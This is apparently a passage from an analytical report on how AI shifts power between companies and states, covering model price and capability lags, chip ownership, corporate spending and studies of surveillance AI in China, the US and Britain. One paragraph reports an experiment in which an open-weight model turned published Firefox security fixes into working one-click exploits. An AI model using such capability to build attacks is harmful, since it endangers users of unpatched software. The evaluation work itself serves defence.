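When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By August 2025 it was selling GPT-5 nano, which Epoch scores higher than GPT-4 (141 against 126), for $0.05 and $0.40. The input price had fallen 600-fold and the output price 150-fold. The saving on a whole task is smaller, because GPT-5 nano gets its score by writing out long chains of reasoning, which the customer pays for.

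Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* interprets falling prices as a sign of both competition and greater efficiency. It also reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A ministry, a newspaper or a criminal gang can therefore run something close to last year's best model without anyone's permission.

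Staying at the frontier, in contrast, is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the amount for 2025. Fewer and fewer companies may be able to afford new capabilities, even if access to old ones is cheap.

### The same lag, read two ways

If a monopoly on an AI capability lasts only six months, a company has little time to exploit it, and a government that the company refuses to serve can soon use a published model instead. This is strong evidence against the version of the weak-state claim in which one company has what every government needs. But the same lag supports the argument about cheap attacks, because a dangerous capability will reach many people in about six months.

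Software companies often publish a security fix in their source code before users receive it as an update. In an experiment published in October 2026, Epoch gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases that required only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. It also notes that publishing a model is irreversible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives both sides. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself against a break-in, and its chief executive says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that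 a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

A shrinking lag should reassure people who mainly fear monopoly and worry people who mainly fear what small groups could do with AI. People who hold both fears, as Suleyman does, can't call a change in the lag simply good or bad without saying which capabilities should spread and which shouldn't.

### Who owns the chips

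Hardware is much more concentrated than models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

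The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to between 8% and 10%. Despite this small share, Chinese companies account for four of the ten developers above, which suggests that a large advantage in computing has given American companies a lead of months rather than years.

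Ownership of AI computing power also differs from its use. Epoch estimates that the five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, that is around 30%. OpenAI used the most (about 1.7 million), probably followed by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though the uncertainty ranges for those three overlap. The rest of the world's AI computing power runs things like advertising systems, search features and other companies' products.

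OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so Google supplies one of its closest competitors. This dependence limits what either company could do on its own, especially if it opposed a government that its suppliers wanted to please. It also means a few cloud companies could gain a lot of influence without having the best model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that it assigns ownership informally, and that some of the data centres have joint owners or serve as collateral for loans.

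Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of AI computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for the first four. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the specialised memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the two main bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were this memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor.

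Nvidia has less power over its customers than its market share suggests. Four or five of them provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and some of those are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. In line with the argument from physical infrastructure, concentration in the supply chain mostly gives power to the United States and its allies, where nearly all these companies are based.

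### What the companies spend

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026, mostly in data centres and their chips: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total of $720–740 billion is more than twice China's military spending in 2024, as estimated by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Only a handful of governments could match it, and they would have to cut programmes that matter to voters or the military.

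Still, these companies need investors to keep lending to them or buying their shares, whereas a government that runs short can raise taxes. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion.

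### Comparing companies with states

Comparisons between companies and countries usually set a company's market value against a country's gross domestic product (GDP). This is a bad comparison because market value is what investors would pay today for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in one day in October 2026, roughly the annual output of Switzerland. No data centre closed and no model got worse as a result, but a country that lost that much output would have lost what its factories, hospitals and farms produce.

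Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP is better but still misleading. If a farmer sells wheat to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, their revenues add up to $4, but GDP counts only the $3 loaf. Large companies buy a great deal from other companies, so their revenue overstates their size relative to a country's.

Revenue and tax are more comparable, since both are money received over a year. Amazon's revenue in 2024 was $638 billion, about as much as all levels of government in Spain collected in tax. In the third quarter of 2026, seven large American technology companies had combined revenue of $645 billion and profit of $142 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. At that rate, their yearly revenue would be about half of the $5.2 trillion that the US federal government collected in fiscal year 2025, and their yearly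 profit would be about a ninth.

Profit is more useful than revenue for comparing power, because most of a company's revenue goes to suppliers and staff before anyone can spend it on politics. By that measure, the seven companies combined are far smaller than the US government but larger than most governments. Governments also have commitments, such as pensions, but they can change them by law.

Even a perfect comparison of companies and states by size would leave out most of what makes a state powerful. Walmart had more revenue than Amazon in 2024, but hardly anybody worries that Walmart will displace the nation-state. Bremmer's technopolar thesis depends on a company controlling something governments can't do without, which is only loosely related to how much money the company has.

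### Models that only a few people can use

The index covers only models that Epoch AI can get scores for. Epoch says leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its tests began. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the model doesn't appear among the April models in Epoch's index, so the public record of who led that spring is missing one of the strongest candidates.

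Restricted access protects people from attackers, but it also lets a private company decide who gets the best tools for breaking into networks or defending them. A bank with access can repair its software months before a bank without it, and a foreign government may have no access. The lag behind the companies' internal models matters more for an AI-enabled coup than the other lags do, and outsiders can't measure it unless the companies give them access.

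### Sovereign AI

Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which fund computing power, models or both within their own territory. These programmes are some of the best evidence that states see dependence as a problem and can act on it, but the sums are small compared with the companies' spending. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer funded by the British government and opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The European Commission wants several AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2025, South Korea's government and companies arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.

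OpenAI was already using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 320 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The European and Korean programmes will use newer chips, each worth more than one H100, so their raw chip counts understate their computing power. But OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the last two years, and it will keep expanding while governments choose sites and sign contracts.

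The results for models are similar. The United Arab Emirates' state-backed Falcon-180B scored 112 in September 2023, when GPT-4 stood at 126. European politicians often present the French company Mistral as the continent's answer to OpenAI, but in April 2026 its best model scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. That is a lag of 16 months, longer than that of the best Chinese open-weight models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's data to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

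Most of these programmes will probably fail if their aim is to rival OpenAI, but they make more sense as insurance. A tax office that runs a published model on a computer in its own country can keep working if an American company or the US government cuts it off, and it loses only some months of progress. Song and colleagues' advice to smaller countries fits this view.

Open-weight models give a country only partial protection against losing access to AI. The chips usually come from Nvidia, so the buyer depends on American export policy each time it wants to replace them. In the first half of 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Nobody can recall a published model, but a company can decide not to publish the next one. A very small country also has to find engineers who can run these systems, and AI companies pay much better.

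### What a short lead is worth

A company can lead the index without having political power. OpenAI was ahead for four fifths of the time between early 2024 and mid-2026, but it couldn't tax anyone, command soldiers or keep its servers running without other companies' consent. The index measures performance on tests, while most of what governments do depends on authority, staff and local knowledge that no model supplies. A government can also become dependent on a company that doesn't have the best model.

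On the other hand, a short lead would matter much more if progress became very fast. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead equals about 5 points. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster while everyone else continued at today's pace, the leader would gain 47 points in four months, more than the 36-point rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Competitors would presumably speed up too once they had similar systems, but the leader might have used its advantage by then.

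A tenfold acceleration is far beyond what researchers have measured, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about a doubling. The supply of chips may also limit acceleration. Epoch AI argues that the top companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total stock has grown because so much of that stock was in other uses. If they come to use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more chips. But if a company did gain such a lead, outsiders might be slow to notice, because the company could gain more by keeping the model for its own use than by selling access to it.

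## Statistical studies of surveillance technology and unrest

If AI enables overbearing surveillance, governments that face unrest should buy it, and unrest should then fall. Economists can test both predictions with records of purchases and protests. The best-known attempt is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. It reports that local unrest leads police to buy the technology, that the technology reduces later unrest, and that the companies that win the contracts then produce more software.

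### What the police bought

Beraja and colleagues started with nearly 3 million contracts that Chinese government bodies issued between 2013 and 2019. They matched these to a list of 7,837 facial recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

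The records of unrest come from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. Beraja and his co-authors counted the protests, demands and threats in each quarter from 2014 to 2020 for each prefecture, an administrative area that usually combines a city with the surrounding countryside.

When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. That is 18 or 19 more reported events and about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Such an increase in unrest would be a major upheaval for most prefectures, since the average was only 2.4 events. Purchases were barely higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that police were responding to the unrest. Police also bought more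 high-resolution cameras.

### Using the weather

This pattern alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more land disputes and more money for its police. Beraja and his co-authors therefore looked for something that affects unrest but doesn't otherwise affect what the police buy, and chose the weather.

Suppose two equally discontented cities are in a country where protests are breaking out. A thunderstorm keeps people indoors in one city while the other stays dry. If the dry city has more protests and its police then buy more facial recognition, discontent can't explain the difference. The study applies this idea to 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility. An algorithm picks the combinations that best predict unrest, and the analysis then uses only the unrest predicted from them to explain purchases.

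The method fails if weather affects purchases other than through unrest. For example, a flood could cause protests about slow relief and also persuade the city to install road cameras. To guard against this, the study controls for local income and government revenue, and it finds that weather alone doesn't predict purchases. But weather alone doesn't predict unrest well either. It predicts unrest mainly when combined with whether unrest is happening elsewhere in China on the same day. A national scandal could therefore still distort the result if it set off protests in some cities and separately made their police nervous enough to buy equipment.

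The weather method gives an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the simpler estimate. However, its algorithm splits the data at random, and when Beraja and his co-authors repeated the analysis with 100 random splits, the median result was 0.24. The weather evidence therefore supports the simpler estimate better than it supports a much larger effect.

### Whether unrest fell

Some kinds of weather normally bring unrest, and the study tests whether they bring less of it where police already have more facial recognition. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The study finds that one standard deviation more facial recognition reduces the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter.

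That estimate is imprecise. In the version with the most controls, the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 54%. In average weather, the technology made almost no difference. *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* (Laursen, 2023) goes further than this result, reporting simply that buying more facial recognition predicts less future unrest.

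The dampening effect was larger where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. The article describes the reduction with both technologies as half, although its coefficients imply between 60% and 70%. But in average weather, prefectures with both had more unrest than others, probably because police had bought the most equipment where unrest was worst.

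The amount of technology the police own isn't random, though the weather may be close to it. A well-run city might both adopt new technology early and handle grievances better. To check this, Beraja and his co-authors looked at facial recognition bought by non-police bodies such as public hospitals, schools and banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. This evidence is useful but weaker than it sounds, because the difference between the police and non-police estimates is not statistically significant at the 5% level if the two are treated as independent.

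Another possibility is that extra police officers, not the software, prevented the unrest. The study has fairly good evidence against this. Controlling for past police hiring barely changes the result, and police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition. A larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs. The drop in hiring fits the worry that AI will reduce the number of people a ruler depends on, although the departments still hired officers. The main analysis doesn't control for spending on informers or online censorship, which may have grown in the same places.

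A contract to buy a surveillance system also doesn't show whether anyone used it. If many of the systems sat idle, the ones in use must have had a larger effect than the average suggests. But Feldstein found that security agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do. People may stay at home because they believe the cameras can recognise them, whether or not they can, so the study can't show whether the systems work or only frighten people.

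### What the companies gained

A company that won its first public security contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Any government contract might have increased output, so Beraja and his co-authors also compared these companies with ones that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. A company with a security contract still produced four to ten more products, but the lowest of these estimates was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

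Contract winners were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. This estimate is surprisingly large, since only 1% of companies with such contracts exported at all. The reason may be that the calculation gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries. The effect on a typical company must be smaller.

Police contracts in calm places raised commercial software production by a similar amount, so the benefit seems to come more from working with the police than from the unrest. According to Laursen, the economists suspect that access to large amounts of real-world data helped. One of them, Noam Yuchtman, warns that repression can harm innovation by driving away talented people and foreign investors.

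In this case the state and the companies gained power together, which fits Bremmer's revised thesis better than the idea that they compete for power. Beraja and his co-authors caution that their results don't show that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its success in AI rests mainly on repression.

### Who imports surveillance AI

The same four economists studied international sales in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, or 15% of the total, while the United States had 215.

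The table shows the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Importing country | All deals | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracy or autocracy | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

By this count, mature democracies imported more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. The paper's claim that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI holds only relative to their imports of other advanced technology. After adjusting for income and distance, they are about as likely as mature democracies to buy it from any given country. But relative to its other high-tech exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American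 exports had no such bias.

When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, its chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. These countries also imported more Chinese weapons in such years. There was no such pattern in mature democracies or in imports of American AI. This supports the prediction that surveillance grows after scares, but only for countries with weak institutions. The data can't rule out that mature democracies respond by buying from their own companies. Yearly records also can't show whether a deal followed the unrest, because a deal in January and a protest in November count as happening together.

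Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. They don't claim that the technology caused the declines, because they think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the declines. This caution seems right, since purchases of American AI show a similar, though less certain, pattern.

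Their figures on regime change are more dramatic. Only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. But even if purchases were unrelated to democratisation, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Countries with little unrest also had fewer opportunities to buy during it, so the two groups probably differed from the start. The paper was still unpublished in November 2025, when Kao (2025) listed it as invited for resubmission to the American Economic Review.

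### Counting surveillance

The export data began with *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report that Feldstein wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Its index recorded AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. These figures don't show that democracies watch their citizens more, because the index mostly records whether a country has a type of technology, so one airport with face scanners counts much like a national network. Rich democracies are also more likely to appear in it because they have more airports, more technology companies and freer newspapers to report on both. The index doesn't separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

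The index had one full-time researcher, helped by volunteers, and the report calls the result a snapshot. When Beraja and colleagues checked its 1,300 citations, they could confirm only 313 as AI trade deals. A citation in the index is therefore poor evidence of a sale, though the other citations aren't necessarily wrong, since the index tracks more than trade. Beraja and colleagues then searched company websites and news reports for further deals, and added companies from a financial database to reduce the bias of starting with a report about surveillance states.

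Their larger data set has problems too. It includes a security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and software that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug traffickers' assets. Neither seems much like surveillance of a whole population. Secret deals are missing, the price is known for only about 5% of the deals, and a small contract counts the same as a huge one. These data are useful for studying which countries trade with each other, but not for ranking countries by how closely they watch their people.

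### Counting unrest

Measures of unrest are no better. Only a quarter of the events in the Chinese study are protests, and nearly half are threats, such as threats to boycott. The export study defines unrest even more broadly, including investigations and expressions of disapproval, and so counts more than 18 million events worldwide. On average, mature democracies have more of these events than other countries, presumably because their newspapers can report them.

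GDELT also misses most Chinese protests. The political scientists Han Zhang and Jennifer Pan used social media posts to identify well over 100,000 collective actions in China between 2010 and 2017, but the study's GDELT data contain only 9,267 events of all three kinds from 2014 to 2020. This would matter little if the omissions were random, but police who buy facial recognition may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. Reported unrest would then fall even if actual unrest did not.

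Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gives similar counts. They also find similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently from one another. These checks make censorship less likely to explain the whole result, but they don't rule it out, because local police can intimidate witnesses and reporters without orders from national censors.

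The article's totals are also hard to reconcile with its summary table. Multiplying out the table's averages gives about 20,000 unrest events, twice the number in the text, and nearly 19,000 facial recognition contracts outside public security, compared with 6,557 in the text. Different counting rules might explain these discrepancies, but the second affects the contracts that the article compares with police purchases.

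### Evidence beyond protest counts

Fewer protests could mean that citizens are content, that they are afraid, or that the police have already arrested the organisers. A 2021 study by the political scientist Xu Xu came closer to measuring freedom by comparing Chinese counties before and after police installed digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists rose and spending on public services fell. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents no longer needs to buy the goodwill of everyone else. This is similar to the argument about states that stop needing their citizens, but in Xu's account the only change is that the government knows who opposes it.

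Surveillance can change whom a government attacks without making it less violent. Anita Gohdes found in 2020 that during Syria's civil war, the government's killings were more targeted in areas with better internet access, where it could monitor communications, and more indiscriminate where it restricted access.

The main evidence on regime survival comes from Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who compared dictatorships between 2000 and 2017. Regimes that survived had used more digital repression on average than those that fell, and dictatorships that used it faced fewer protests. But their measure combines surveillance with censorship and internet shutdowns, and it relies on ratings by country experts, who may overrate a regime's digital repression because they know the regime survived. Rich, well-organised dictatorships may also be better at surviving and at monitoring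 the internet.

Digital technology can also help protesters. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analysed 13.2 billion Chinese microblog posts from 2009 to 2013 and found that social media helped protests and strikes spread from city to city despite censorship. Facial recognition may have reduced unrest in some of the same cities where social media was increasing it, so we can't tell from the effect of one technology whether technology as a whole favours the state.

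Studies in democracies have mostly measured effects on crime. A 2019 review of 40 years of research, much of it from Britain and the United States, found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with surveillance cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Most of those systems relied on people to watch the screens, so the review provides little evidence about what AI would add. It is consistent with the Chinese finding that cameras alone did little to prevent unrest.

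### From recognising faces to reading messages

The Chinese purchases all happened before 2020. In that period, police bought software mainly to match a face to a name, so *AI-tocracy* doesn't refute Anastasopoulos and Lian, whose doubts are about predicting who will become a threat.

The study also ends before China's zero-covid policy made surveillance much more intrusive. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument, describes "threshold whiplash", in which a government cracks down, retreats after a backlash, and tightens its controls again when a new threat appears. A modest reduction in unrest during ordinary times could still be followed by a large outbreak, which a few years of quarterly data may not include.

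Systems that read messages could have a larger effect than facial recognition, because they might identify organisers before a protest starts. This is a reasonable guess, but evidence about facial recognition can't confirm it. Laursen quotes Yuchtman as saying that the effect of other forms of AI, outside China's local police, is a question for future research. That research will need better measures of unrest than news reports, because a protest that police stop at the planning stage won't appear in GDELT's event counts.

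## Surveillance systems already in use

The statistical studies mostly count contracts and protests, so they show little about how officials use surveillance software. Evidence of its use comes from leaked files, court testimony, procurement notices and the few police forces that publish figures. In some places these systems already cover whole populations, but the people who run them often have bad data and more leads than they can follow.

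### Six systems compared

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from countries with very different governments. They followed each system across ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing and testing to oversight. At each stage they looked for features that could support authoritarian practices, such as punishing people before they act, excluding minorities, or keeping safeguards only for show.

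| System | Country | Purpose | Feature the comparison criticises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flags "suspicious" residents of Xinjiang | Combines medical, utility, location and phone data |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | Police used a payment system to detain protesters |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommends suspected militants in Gaza as targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
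| Flock Safety | United States | Records licence plates | Police can give vague reasons for a search |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with a watchlist | Operators had wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged welfare applications for fraud checks | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

Sania and her co-authors expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found that they were much the same in both. Officials took data that people had handed over for everyday purposes and used it for policing. The rules had gaps, and staff skipped required checks. None of this needed very advanced AI.

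The similarity partly results from the method. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research, so a country with strong courts could look much like a country with none. They also chose systems with enough public information in English, which favours those that journalists have already exposed. Journalists report little on networks that police run lawfully, and nothing on secret ones until someone leaks their existence. The six cases can therefore show that abuse happens in democracies, but not how common it is.

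Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after it performed worse than the existing method in a pilot. The Xinjiang platform was still expanding, according to sources that Sania and colleagues examined mostly in mid-2025.

### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use a phone app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the app in 2018 and had a security company reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the findings.

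The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity use and petrol stations, and from devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Officials add what they learn on home visits, such as a person's blood type and bank account. The platform links all of this to a national identity number, and the collection seems to cover everyone in Xinjiang, including its 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

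The software looks for departures from what the authorities consider normal. It may flag someone who uses too much electricity, drives a car registered to somebody else or has a relative with a new phone number. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. When the platform flags someone, it sends an officer a "mission" to investigate the person and report back.

Much of this surveillance appears to run on simple if-then rules. The state-owned company behind the platform had promised a system that would predict terrorism, but a rule about who owns a car doesn't require AI. Human Rights Watch never connected to the central servers, so it couldn't rule out more sophisticated analysis there. Other parts, such as cameras that recognise faces, do use AI.

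Crude rules were enough for mass detention. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week of June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two thirds of those flagged were detained.

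The platform also needs a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, or about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, although they didn't all serve at once. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up with the work the platform created. The app also scores officials on their performance, which helps the government control them as well as the population.

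The Chinese government defends its methods in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism and said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Nobody can check that figure independently, and Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly. Many, perhaps all, of the platform's practices appear to break Chinese law too, but this has made little difference because residents have no independent court to complain to.

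### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called ELITE, built by the data company Palantir, to find people to deport. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises internal documents that the news site 404 Media reviewed. ELITE puts possible targets on a map, produces a file on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. The data come from government databases, commercial brokers and the open internet. Sources reportedly include the federal health department, which runs Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

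Officers' sworn testimony and later reporting indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it expects many people with an immigration issue to live. Starting with a neighbourhood instead of a named suspect is a step towards mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE more modestly, as a source of cleaned-up addresses that should not be the main basis for legally significant decisions. Under that description, ELITE is exempt from stricter federal rules for "high impact" AI.

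Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the government has not disclosed how accurate the scores are or how agents check them. According to Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. Banner & Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who argues that software like his protects privacy because it can restrict what each official sees and record every search. He is right about what the software can do, but the agency decides who gets access, and ICE gave some new employees access before they had passed background checks.

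A case from Maine shows how a record can affect someone no court has convicted. In January 2026 an agent photographed people observing immigration arrests and noted details of their vehicles. He created records on eight of them in another Palantir system because, the government says, he thought they might threaten officers. According to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, the government has acknowledged that one of these records led to a border stop two months later. The stop was much milder than anything in Xinjiang, but consequences like this might discourage people from watching the police.

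ICE has also searched voter rolls for fraud, with poor results so far. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* describes internal records in which investigators reported taking in 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department and 48.4 million from other sources. By late May 2026, ICE had opened 418 voter-fraud cases and had not referred 318 of them for prosecution. The internal records don't include the total number of convictions or how many cases came from the data analysis. Palantir says voter rolls have never gone into ELITE.

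### Licence-plate readers

Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities and connect to databases that include the FBI's national list of wanted people and stolen vehicles. An officer can receive an alert when a listed car passes, or search past sightings to see where a car has been.

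Police have to record a reason for each search, which is the main internal safeguard, but many entries are too vague to audit. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Local police have also shared data informally with federal agents, which can undermine state laws against such sharing.

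The databases behind the cameras contain errors too. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a mother and several children at gunpoint after an alert for a stolen vehicle, which was actually a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. Even a perfect camera would not have prevented this mistake, because the camera read the number correctly and the officers failed to check the state and vehicle type.

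Flock claimed in 2024 that police use its technology to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. Flock employees wrote the study behind this claim, and one of the academics who oversaw it later expressed doubts about it. The company's license plate cameras surely help solve some crimes, since a plate number is often the best lead in a car theft, but there is no good independent estimate of how many.

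### Facial recognition on British streets

British police have published much more about their surveillance systems than the American agencies have. Their live facial recognition software compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist. When it finds a possible match, officers look at the two images and decide whether to stop the person. London's policy allows police to use live facial recognition at crime hotspots, at major events or sensitive sites, and where they have intelligence that a wanted person will be nearby. If there is no match, the software deletes the person's biometric data immediately.

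London's Metropolitan Police says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that it has made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024. More than 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. The force also says about 80% of Londoners support the technology.

Results elsewhere have been weaker. The London totals below come from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and the figures for Hampshire and Suffolk come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch publicised the railway figures in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

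| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | About 3,500 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, year to October 2026 | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |
| London railway stations, 2026 trial | Over 330,000 | No correct alerts | – |

These counts include people who walked past more than once. They may also include arrests the software didn't cause, since two of Suffolk's four arrests took place during a deployment with no alerts.

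The strongest claim about reduced crime comes from Croydon, in south London, where police tested fixed facial recognition cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. According to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*, police made about 170 arrests and reported 10.5% less crime than in the same months a year earlier. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal effects, but not for a general fall in crime or any effect of extra officers on the street. A comparison with similar town centres would be more convincing.

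The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says facial recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* could trace only about a thousand arrests a year to live systems, nearly all of them in London. The ministry's figure may include searches of recorded images, but it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live systems.

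### False alerts and wrongful arrests

London's facial recognition cameras produced 12 false alerts in 2025, or about one for every 290,000 faces, and police made more than 80 arrests for each false alert. The earlier argument that even a very accurate system mostly flags the wrong people therefore doesn't apply here. It was based on a rate of one false alarm per hundred innocent people, but the rate can be thousands of times lower when a system matches faces to known photographs.

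The errors may affect some racial groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. If the passers-by had resembled London's population, which is about 13% black, eight out of ten would have been extremely unlikely by chance. But police use the cameras in particular neighbourhoods, and a watchlist with many black faces would also produce more false matches with black passers-by. The figure is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is at fault.

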